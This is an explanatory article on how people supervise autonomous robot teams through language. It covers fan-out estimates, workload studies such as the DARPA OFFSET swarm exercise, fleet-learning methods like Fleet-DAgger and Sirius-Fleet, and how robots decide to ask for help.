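# Supervising robot teams through language: how people monitor autonomous robots and give feedback that changes what they learn

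## What does it mean for a person to be on the loop?

When a person supervises a robot team through language, the robots choose their own actions while the person watches them, steps in when needed, and speaks or types to them. Some of what the person says matters only for the current job, but some can change how the robots behave on later jobs, because many robots now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Since the 1970s, human factors engineers have studied how people oversee automatic machines, while machine learning researchers study how a machine can improve from a person's judgement of it. Both fields use the phrase "human on the loop", but they do not quite agree on its meaning.

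### One search team, run three ways

Three robots, two all-terrain vehicles and a four-legged walker, might search a collapsed tunnel for survivors. A person sits at a base station with a map and pictures from the robots' cameras.

With a human in the loop, each robot stops at every junction, sends back a picture and waits for the person to choose a branch. The team depends on the person's action or approval as part of its normal operation. With a human on the loop, the robots split the tunnels among themselves and keep moving, while the person follows them on the map and redirects any robot that is wasting time or heading for trouble. Under full autonomy, the person launches the robots and cannot direct them again until they come back. If the person fell asleep, the in-the-loop team would stop at the next junctions. The other two teams would keep going, but the on-the-loop team would no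 longer have anyone to correct its mistakes.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, compared something close to the last two arrangements at a test site in Brisbane. They hid 16 objects (ropes, helmets, drills, a mannequin for a survivor) on a course and ran 12 half-hour missions, usually with three robots. In six missions, the operator could intervene whenever he liked. In the other six, he started the robots but then could not control their movements, even when he saw one getting stuck. The supervised teams found 90 of 96 objects, and the unsupervised teams found 81.

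The operator used remote control for at most about three minutes in any mission. For 70% of the time in the supervised missions, the robots worked in "directed autonomy". In this mode, the operator assigns a task or marks part of the map as a priority, and the robots bid for the work so that the best-placed one takes it. On one course, where an obstacle had narrowed a passage, the robots got stuck when working alone, but the operator got his team through. The overall gain of nine extra objects is modest, and it comes from two expert operators at one site. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) notes that Robinson and colleagues also identified occasions when intervening was unnecessary or a disadvantage.

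Even the autonomous missions involved people. In both kinds of mission, the detection software raised so many false alarms that a person had to confirm every find before it scored, and a safety observer followed each robot with an emergency stop. So in a single autonomous mission, nobody was steering, somebody was in the loop for reporting finds, and several people were on the loop for collisions. Because the loop terms describe one function of a system at a time, saying that a team has a human on the loop means little without naming the function, such as steering or reporting.

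### Where the idea comes from

The older name for most of this is supervisory control. A machine uses its own computer to sense and act by itself for a while, and a person monitors it from a distance, occasionally giving it new instructions or taking over directly. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined the idea for underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. It suited undersea work because the jobs varied too much for fixed automation, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. Supervisory control also works well over a slow communication link, because the machine handles anything urgent itself and a delay only reduces how often the person can assign tasks.

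In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The supervisor does this learning, and the machine's behavior stays the same unless a person reprograms it.

For robots, the loop is a real circuit. Sensors send information to a controller, which instructs the motors, and their movements change what the sensors pick up next. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the picture of a human in that circuit back to a drawing by Sheridan. It objects to the picture's spread into AI systems that make decisions about people, where it argues that no such circuit exists and the phrase "human in the loop" mostly serves to reassure. "On the loop" came into use as automation grew in military, aviation and vehicle systems. A 2009 US Air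 Force plan, quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*, predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. In arguments about autonomous weapons, these terms refer more narrowly to whether a person must start an attack or can only abort one. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes control of humanoid robots that ranges from direct teleoperation to high-level supervision, and treats timely intervention across a whole fleet as an open problem.

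### How robots learn

Robots that learn change the supervisor's job, and it takes a few terms to see how.

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, and learning means adjusting them. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Huang and Pompili (2024) write a robot's policy as a function π(o, a), which gives the probability that the robot takes action a when it observes o. For example, a robot at a fork might go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2.

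Imitation learning trains a policy on examples of a person controlling the robot. A computer records what the robot observes and what the person does, and training adjusts the policy until it makes similar choices in similar situations. The method depends on good examples, and the robot may do badly in situations they don't cover.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the search team the formula might give 10 points for each object found and take off 5 for each collision. Training tries to raise the total return,

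R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number usually a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an object found ten steps from now adds about 3.5 points instead of 10. The robot learns what the formula scores, which may not be what the designer wanted. If the formula has no term for frightening a survivor, training gives the robot no reason to avoid it. The method also needs a great deal of experience. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, count this among its basic problems and treat human feedback as one way to shorten the process.

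In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots learn at once in one environment, and each robot's results depend on what the others do. This is harder under partial observability, where each robot senses only part of the situation and, as Sun and colleagues point out, cannot directly observe its teammates' actions or their effects. A robot that turns into an empty tunnel may be unable to tell whether a teammate has just cleared it. The supervisor sees more of the situation than any one robot does, but only what the robots send back.

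A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, which lets it interpret and produce sentences on almost any subject. In robot supervision, it mostly translates the supervisor's words into something the rest of the system can use, such as a plan, a label on recorded behaviour, a reward or a constraint.

### The 2024 proposal and a muddle over words

Sun, Huang and Pompili brought these ideas together in a short survey of systems in which LLMs make decisions for a team or carry messages between its members. One of their four suggestions for future research is a "language-enabled" framework with a human in or on the loop. The robots would report their status, explain their decisions and ask for clarification in ordinary language, and the person would answer the same way. Sun and colleagues did not build or test such a system.

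The work available to Sun and colleagues also involved less learning than their title suggests. Eight of the ten frameworks they compare involve no training. In those eight, a ready-made LLM receives a description of the situation and produces a decision. The abstract of the published version replaces "reinforcement learning" with "decision-making", which fits the contents better. The difference matters to a supervisor because a system that does no training will lose their remarks after the mission unless it stores them somewhere.

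The letter is inconsistent about whether giving feedback puts a person in the loop or on the loop. Sun and colleagues first define a human in the loop as another agent whose actions affect the environment, and a human on the loop as someone who supervises without taking part in decisions. They then class corrective feedback and rewards as in-the-loop, and leave the on-the-loop person to monitor and to intervene only when necessary. But their diagram of a human-on-the-loop framework shows people supervising robots and giving them feedback. The only work they cite for on-the-loop, a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, is about training a system on people's preferences, which are a form of feedback.

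Other papers use the terms differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "in the loop" to software that drives the decisions itself and brings in a person selectively, to supervise or handle exceptions. Many others would call that "on the loop". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) combines the two terms into a single design approach. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) uses a strict sense of "on the loop", in which the machine runs the whole job and the person intervenes only on their own judgement, never at the system's request.

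Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, which governs what a machine does now, from a learning loop, which runs from behaviour to human judgement to changed behaviour. They stress that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. One person can have a different role in each loop. For example, a team of search robots may move through the tunnels without asking anyone, while its policy improves only when somebody rates the last mission. That person is on the control loop and in the learning loop, so both halves of the letter's account describe the job correctly.

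From here on, "the loop" means the control loop. Human-on-the-loop means that robots act without approval for each step while a person monitors them and can intervene. A person who gives feedback is still on the loop, not in it, as long as the robots do not have to wait for the feedback. The same is true if a robot occasionally calls for help. On this point, the definition is looser than the one in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*.

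### Command, correction, feedback

A supervisor's sentence can do three different jobs.

| | Example | What it changes | When the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Search the lower tunnel next." | The task | Once a robot has planned the new task |
| Correction | "Stop, back up, go left of the barrel." | What a robot is doing now | Within seconds, if it is to help at all |
| Feedback | "You keep searching rooms that another robot has finished." | The policy, the reward function or stored memory | At the next similar situation if the system stores the remark; after further training if the policy has to change |

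The same sentence can serve different purposes, depending on what the system does with it. "Keep away from the stairs" can be a condition on a task, a warning to a robot that is about to fall, or a lesson for every later mission. The supervisor cannot tell which from the robot's immediate behaviour. A robot may turn away from the stairs when told to, but drive straight at them again next week if nothing changed its policy, reward function or memory.

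Writers on machine learning often use "feedback" more loosely. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi count as natural-language feedback both tasks that a person wrote out before training began and remarks that a person makes while the robot is learning. They also report a useful distinction between instructions, which carry information about the policy, and descriptions, which carry information about the reward function. The instruction "Turn left here" applies at one junction, while the description "Survivors are usually near the exits" indicates what is worth looking for and still applies in a building with a different layout.

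### What words add to buttons, and what they cost

A supervisor using a control panel can give only the commands its designer foresaw. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) compares language with map interfaces that accept "go to" and "search" commands, and with virtual reality and gesture control, which allow finer remote driving. It argues that these interfaces demand more input from the person, leave fewer decisions to the robots and can express less. Earlier robot inspection teams also had to be told what to inspect before they started, whereas a supervisor who can talk to the robots can give them a new task partway through. The paper is arguing for its own language interface, but it is hard to dispute that language allows requests no menu includes, such as "check anywhere a child might have hidden".

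Language can also carry the reason for an instruction. Deleting a waypoint (a point on the map that a robot drives to) removes one destination, but telling the robots "Skip that room, the floor is giving way" also gives them, if they can use it, grounds for avoiding other rooms with bad floors. Language is also appealing because most people can already talk, so they may need less training. The two operators in the Brisbane missions each had about 100 hours of experience with their system, while Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi describe work in which non-experts repaired a learned policy through plain-language remarks. The two cases are too different for a fair comparison of training time.

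The first drawback of language is ambiguity. "Go back to the last room" doesn't specify which robot should go, or whether the last room is the one it searched most recently or the one at the end of the corridor. A waypoint has coordinates and avoids both ambiguities. The robot can ask for clarification, but this takes time and attention, and attention already limits how many robots one person can supervise.

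The second drawback is delay. In one driving system in the same survey, software first turns speech into text, and a classifier then matches the text to an action the car can perform. Each stage takes time and can go wrong. An LLM may also add the time needed to send data to a remote computer, since Sun and colleagues judged in 2024 that running one on a robot's own hardware was impractical. Even with instant processing, a robot moving at one metre per second covers three metres while its supervisor speaks a three-second sentence. The safety observers in Brisbane had an emergency stop for when a robot was about to hit something, and a spoken warning would have been a poor substitute.

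## How many robots can one person supervise?

While a supervisor helps one robot, the others must operate unattended. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise before performance suffers. It depends on how long a robot can operate without attention and how much attention it then needs.

### The basic estimate

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A robot's neglect time is how long it can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. For this robot, that is roughly the time it takes to reach the next obstacle. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again.

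Neglect time depends on the environment and the user as well as the robot. It is shorter when there are more trees, and a user who distrusts the robot will step in before it needs help. Driving more slowly makes neglect time longer, but that doesn't help if the robot needs to arrive quickly.

Suppose each robot in a search team works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the supervisor's time. Each robot takes up 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth of the supervisor's time, so five robots would take up all of it. Writing NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, one robot takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the supervisor's time. Fan-out (FO) is one divided by that fraction:

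FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

With the numbers above, the formula gives 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 robots. While one robot works alone for 60 seconds, the supervisor can help four others for 15 seconds each. The "+ 1" is the robot working alone.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea to study how a person could use the time a robot leaves free, for example to manage more robots. Olsen and Goodrich also suggest measuring fan-out directly, either by adding robots until the team's results stop improving or by giving someone more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment.

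The estimate of five leaves the supervisor no time to rest, look at the map or answer a colleague. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, three robots would keep the supervisor busy 60% of the time and four would keep them busy 80% of the time, so staying below 70% would limit the supervisor to three robots.

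### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic formula works only if each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the last one. In practice, a robot may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot, or because the supervisor has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 15 seconds on average, the estimate falls from five robots to 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3. This is a rough way to account for waiting. A queued robot takes none of the supervisor's time, but it isn't working either. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

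In an experiment to measure the delays, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, supervised four simulated attack drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the supervisor had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Delays from queueing averaged 35 seconds, while delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, where the total includes the time people spent solving problems.

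Including the delays lowered the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software helped. The 36% drop was for drones that armed and fired automatically unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is close to a pure on-the-loop arrangement. The people who struggled most had software that warned them of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed help. Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are weak evidence. The large share of unnoticed problems is stronger evidence, and it means faster commands alone would not have removed most of the delay.

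### Robots that fail together or depend on each other

A robot's waiting time depends on how many other robots need help at the same moment. Suppose a radio failure stops all five robots in the example. The supervisor helps the first immediately, but the fifth waits a minute, and the average wait is 30 seconds. If this happened every time the robots needed help, the estimate would fall to 60 / (15 + 30) + 1, or about 2.3. With three robots, the average wait would be 15 seconds and the estimate would be exactly three. So a supervisor who could handle five robots on a perfect schedule could handle only three if they always needed help at the same time.

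Both formulas also assume that the robots are identical and independent, but those in a search team usually aren't. If one robot in a tunnel relays the radio signal for two others, its breakdown can stop all three. Sending one robot down a different branch may force another to change its route. If the team includes both wheeled and walking robots, the supervisor also has to remember what each one can do, which Olsen and Goodrich treat as an extra burden of switching between robots.

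Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction time to increase with team size, because the supervisor takes longer to find the robot that most needs help. A team can be too big for its task, however much free time the supervisor has. Robots that all start from the same corner get in each other's way, and sending more may achieve nothing.

Cooperation between robots sometimes saves the supervisor work. In the Brisbane missions, for example, the bidding meant that the operator didn't have to work out which robot to send.

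### What changes when the supervisor can talk

A supervisor can say "Everyone out, the roof is moving" in about three seconds, whether the team has three robots or thirty. If a 15-second interaction dealt with five robots at once, it would take only three seconds per robot, and the basic formula would give 60 / 3 + 1 = 21 robots. This works only if all five need the same instruction at the same time, so group instructions are most useful when one problem affects the whole team and the same remedy works for every robot. The supervisor still has to deal individually with a problem that affects only one robot, such as getting wedged behind a barrel.

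*HMCF* (2025) describes a group chat in which the supervisor can type a message to the whole team, or instruct one robot by typing "@" and its name. Typing to a single robot may well be slower than clicking on it and then on a map, especially when the supervisor only wants to send it somewhere.

The possible saving in effort is also smaller than it looks, because giving the instruction is only part of an interaction. Olsen and Goodrich divide the supervisor's effort into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most. Speaking does little to shorten that step, but it can help with expressing a plan that is awkward to enter through controls. For example, "Look behind the boiler" could replace several waypoints and a camera command.

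Software can also misinterpret spoken commands. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested a system for commanding individual drones, named teams or every drone at once. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, and a small language model extracted the action and the drone or team that should carry it out. The system got both right for 70% of commands with clear audio and 63% with background noise. With clear audio, it identified the correct action for 92% of commands but the correct drone or team for only 75%, partly because the speech software often confused words such as "two" and "too", or "red" and "read".

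Ameri and colleagues made the test deliberately difficult by leaving the name of the drone or team out of some commands, to imitate an overloaded supervisor. They used synthetic voices in 11 accents and no human participants, so the test measured accuracy and not workload. But accuracy affects how long commands take. If the supervisor had to repeat a three-second command until the system got it right, a 70% success rate would mean about 4.3 seconds of speaking on average, plus the time taken to notice each mistake. The design also requires confirmation when the model's confidence is low or the command is critical, such as aborting a mission. This is sensible when one misheard word could redirect a whole team, but each confirmation adds interaction time.

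### A hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell

This arithmetic suggests small teams, and so did much of the early research. Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that earlier results showed that people's workload rose with the number of ground robots and that overall performance often fell.

The main evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with a simple yes. They studied one team at the programme's final exercise, held at an urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team brought 139 small drones and 44 ground robots, though it had hoped to bring at least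 250 vehicles. It also used simulated vehicles, which the commander could direct in the same way as real ones.

The vehicles had to search the site for printed tags that represented things such as enemies, explosives and a high-value target. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the vehicles directly. They used hand controllers to choose orders from menus. A typical order was to survey a building. Software could then select suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could swap with others automatically.

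The team had also written mission plans in advance. On 16 November, the commander started the mission by launching a plan with eight orders, each covering several vehicles. The commander was therefore supervising groups and tasks most of the time. The plan saved the commander effort in the same way that a sentence addressed to a group would, but without speech.

One person commanded the vehicles, but many others helped run the operation. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, and others changed drone batteries and operated the software that sent out the orders. One person walked through the launch area with a device that reactivated drones "neutralised" in the exercise, while another told the commander which plans and orders to issue. The experimenter relayed radio messages.

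Adams and colleagues measured workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software combined estimates of mental, physical, speech and hearing demands with a value for visual demand. It scaled the result from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. Across 12 shifts and about 22 hours of data, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) reached that level.

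The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimates of visual demand used average values from an existing model. These averages could not show moments of visual overload, which is a serious gap because the job depended heavily on vision. Stress also seems to have made the estimates of physical effort too high, since they relied partly on heart rate and breathing. The commanders rated their own workload at an average of 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the sensor-based estimates.

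Some periods were more difficult than the overall average. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles while official visitors watched, and 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles. The commander then deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated, though not necessarily all at once.

The longest continuous overload came the next day and lasted just over four minutes. The team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles because its mobile network kept failing, and the commander was struggling to issue orders. The faulty system caused this overload, not the number of vehicles. One commander also said that whenever the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles, picking them one by one was slow and error-prone, and left commanders "stuck in the mud", unable to think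 about the wider mission.

The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system over four years. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated vehicles because rain kept the team indoors. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, and the study is good evidence that an expert with a crew can direct around a hundred highly autonomous vehicles in groups. But they did not compare the same mission with smaller and larger teams, so the study doesn't measure fan-out, which would require finding the number of vehicles at which performance begins to suffer.

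### Newer experiments

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that current deployments in difficult environments still assign an operator, or a team of operators, to each robot. In recent experiments, researchers have mostly looked for interfaces that make the operator's job easier, without testing how performance changes as robots are added.

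*HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing a team of mobile robots with ordinary remote control. Average workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5. The mixed-reality group reported less frustration but more mental demand. The interface also helped people coordinate the robots. They tended to send the robots to search different areas, while people using remote control often concentrated on one robot at a time.

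In *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination*, Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2026) tested their interface by having 18 pairs of people control three robots. It used temporary control rights to stop both people in a pair from commanding the same robot. Pairs coordinated better when they shared one virtual map in the same physical space than when each person had a separate copy. A second supervisor therefore adds some work, because the two people have to keep track of each other as well as the robots.

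Controlling fewer things may make a swarm easier to supervise. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) compared direct remote control with a sheepdog-inspired approach in which a helper robot guides the swarm. People rated their workload lower with the helper (9.66 on a 21-point scale) than without it (11.87). How tightly the swarm held together made no significant difference to workload. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm with upper-body movements. They finished 19.4% faster than with a handheld transmitter, but the study found higher physical demand and no difference in total workload. Faster control therefore does not necessarily leave a supervisor with more attention for other robots.

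None of these experiments had people supervise the same team once by speech and once through a map or menus, so they can't show whether talking increases fan-out. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), people worked with three robots through natural language in 13 sessions. Each session had about nine conversations to coordinate the work, and robots led slightly more than half. That may be useful when a robot has noticed something the person has missed. But a conversation takes up the supervisor's time whoever starts it, so an experiment comparing speech with a map or menus would need to count the robots' questions and suggestions as well as the supervisor's commands.

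## How does the supervisor know which robot needs attention?

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most of the delay came from problems the supervisor had not noticed. Designers have tried three ways to help supervisors notice such problems sooner. The supervisor can scan all the robots and choose which to help, each robot can assess its own situation and request help, or separate software can monitor the robots and rank them or raise an alarm.

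### Watching every robot

A person who scans all the robots can spot problems that no programmer anticipated, but has to divide their attention. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) rejects scanning for large fleets, citing earlier research that people get tired and cannot focus on many robots at once. It also describes an attempt to help the person scan, in which software learned a supervisor's preferences while they looked after four robots, then used those preferences to help them look after 12.

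*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the scanning but split the supervision of 12 real robots between two people. A floor operator walked among the robots, called for takeovers and put objects back in place by hand. A teleoperator at a virtual reality station took remote control when needed. A trained model also predicted when a robot needed a takeover, so either the model or a person could trigger one. After training on this data, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four handling tasks, and their throughput was 1.7 to 4.2 times that of the model they started with. These figures measure the whole process, including the software that selected useful recordings, so they don't show how reliably the floor operator noticed trouble.

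Zhai and colleagues argue that watching many robots at once also makes recurring failures easier to recognise. A robot that asks for help can report only its own difficulty. But the floor operator was in the same room as the robots, an advantage that the supervisor of a search team in a tunnel doesn't have.

### Fleet-DAgger step by step

Hoque and colleagues studied N robots with M human supervisors, where M is much smaller than N. The robots all use the same policy but work separately, so they are a fleet and not a team. DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation", an earlier form of imitation learning that keeps adding a person's new examples to the training data. At each time step, Fleet-DAgger works as follows:

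1. A priority function gives every robot a score, based on its situation and the current policy. A score of zero means that it needs no help.
2. Anyone already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which stops people from switching constantly. They stay longer if the robot's priority remains high.
3. The software sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.
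4. The person takes remote control, or resets the robot if it has failed in a way it cannot recover from, such as falling over. During remote control, the software records each situation and the action the person chose.
5. Training updates the shared policy using all the human examples collected so far.

When a person takes over a robot, they correct it immediately and give the whole fleet something to learn from, although they teach by driving it rather than by speaking.

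The priority function determines which robot gets help. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method for a single robot, triggers a request for help when the situation is unfamiliar or the robot is likely to fail, which is called novelty and risk gating. One way to estimate unfamiliarity is to train several copies of a policy on different parts of the data and measure how much their chosen actions differ. A separate network estimates the chance of failure from past examples. For a fleet, the software must also turn these estimates into a ranking of the robots.

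Hoque and colleagues' preferred version, C.U.R., prioritizes robots that have already failed, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk of failing. It ignores failed robots for an initial period because an untrained policy would soon fail again after a reset, and people's time is better spent providing examples by remote control.

### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues score each way of allocating help by its return on human effort (ROHE):

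ROHE = E[ (M / N) × Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) / (1 + Σₜ ‖αₜ‖²) ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the total reward that all the robots earn at step t, and E is the average over possible runs. The table αₜ has a row for each robot and a column for each person, with a 1 where that person is helping that robot and a 0 elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm ‖αₜ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the number of people helping at that step. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

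Suppose 10 supervisors spend 2,000 steps helping 100 robots, which complete 500 tasks worth one point each. Hoque and colleagues measured human time in hundreds of steps, so the return on human effort (ROHE) is (10/100) × 500 / (1 + 20), or about 2.4. If the supervisors needed 1,000 steps for the same result, the ROHE would be about 4.5.

The simulations used 100 robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The supervisors were trained computer programs, not people. Over 10,000 steps, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the alternatives and had a higher ROHE on all three, by up to 8.8 times. Of the group sizes tested on the walking tasks, 10 supervisors gave the highest ROHE. With larger groups, the robots completed more tasks, but the extra help added little. A single supervisor was constantly resetting robots and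 couldn't keep up with their failures.

The advantage was less clear when Hoque and colleagues ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps without remote control. With the two-legged robot, the policy trained with C.U.R. succeeded 771 times, compared with 746 for a policy trained with a similar amount of help sent at random. With the robotic hand, random help produced the better policy, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. So the allocation that completes the most tasks during training does not always produce the best policy.

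The physical experiment used four robot arms and two members of the research team. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target by choosing one of four pushes, while the two people corrected the arms over the internet or put the cube back by hand. The arms made 12,000 pushes across four methods with three trials each. C.U.R. had the highest ROHE, the most successes, the fewest resets and the least idle time, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that risk is harder to estimate from camera images, and that the people's choices made the uncertainty measure less reliable. When two pushes were equally good, a person might choose either, so the policy looked uncertain even though the robot needed no help.

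ROHE counts only the time people spend helping. Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors always understand every robot's situation and can switch between robots instantly, so the formula leaves out the work that Olsen and Goodrich suspected limits fan-out the most. They also assume that the robots are independent. In a search team, a robot relaying the radio signal for two others should get help before a robot that works alone and is just as likely to fail. A score based on each robot's own situation would not account for this.

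### A separate monitor

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system with a separate monitor for a fleet of robot arms. The monitor uses a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show over the next few steps, to generate several possible futures. A failure predictor checks these futures for situations like those in which people have intervened before, and a novelty detector measures how far the predicted images are from anything in the fleet's past data. If either raises an alarm, the system asks a person to watch that robot and decide whether to take control.

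After each round of work, the software labels the moments just before every supervisor intervention as failures and retrains the failure predictor. The software also adjusts the novelty threshold for each task, so that robots ask for help less often on tasks where people rarely have to correct them. In tests on five simulated tasks, monitors with fixed thresholds either caused too many interventions or let performance fall.

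Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet on 12 simulated and 10 real handling tasks. With people helping when asked, the robots succeeded more than 95% of the time. Over three rounds, their success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robots. On a simulated coffee-making task, the monitor scored 99.4% for agreement with a person's interventions when it combined the two alarms, compared with 87.0% for failure prediction alone and 85.1% for novelty detection alone.

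The first round required full human supervision, because the monitor had no interventions to learn from. Only five people took part, and the tasks involved slow movements that are easy to correct by remote control. A mistake that the supervisors miss in the first round never becomes a failure label, so the failure predictor has no direct way to learn it.

Later systems use larger streams of data. Zhai and colleagues describe two from 2026, SOP and Learning While Deploying, in which whole fleets send their experience and people's interventions to one central learner.

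### Asking only when help is likely to work

A robot can need help that the supervisor is unable to give. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot to consider both its own chances of success and how much a person's help was likely to improve them. They compared this with simple rules that raised an alert if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10 seconds. These rules are easy to understand but don't account for whether a person could help.

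The learned system predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after help. These predictions shape what the network learns, but a separate estimate of future reward determines whether the robot sends an alert. During training, exploring new ground earns one point. An alert earns 6 to 11 points if the help is useful, depending on how much new area the robot then explores, and loses one point if the help achieves nothing. If nobody responds, the alert loses one point if the robot gets moving by itself and earns one if the robot stays stuck, because it did need help.

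Jiang and colleagues trained the system on 134 simulated missions, then tested it in simulation and with people supervising a real robot. They report more efficient exploration, fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novices, with no loss of performance for experts. The system handles only one robot at a time, but a supervisor of a team would also need to know which robot would benefit most from the next minute of help. *HECTOR* (2026) addresses communication with larger fleets through a protocol that lets the operator and the robots send requests to each other.

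### How a robot decides to ask in words

Sometimes a robot can move well but does not know what the supervisor wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this problem called KnowNo. An LLM reads the person's instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and gives the LLM all five as a multiple-choice question, with a letter for each option. The probability that the LLM assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

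These confidences may be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. The designers first collect N example situations and label the correct action in each. For every example, they calculate

κ = 1 − (the LLM's confidence in the correct action)

They then choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off, q, is the score whose position in this list is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

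For example, suppose that in nine test situations the LLM's confidence in the correct action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70, and the robot keeps any action with a confidence of at least 0.30.

The supervisor now says "Go back to the last room". The LLM gives 0.48 to the room the robot searched most recently, 0.37 to the room at the end of the corridor, and 0.15 to the other three actions combined. Two actions pass the threshold, so the robot asks which room the supervisor means. If the supervisor says "Go back to the boiler room" and one action gets 0.91, the robot goes without asking. Setting ε to 0.1 would lower the threshold to 0.10, so the robot would usually keep more actions and ask more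 often.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the remaining set contains the correct action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the LLM's confidences are poor, because bad confidences lead to larger sets and more questions. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples. A threshold set in offices may not work in a collapsed tunnel.
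- The text given to the LLM must describe the scene correctly.
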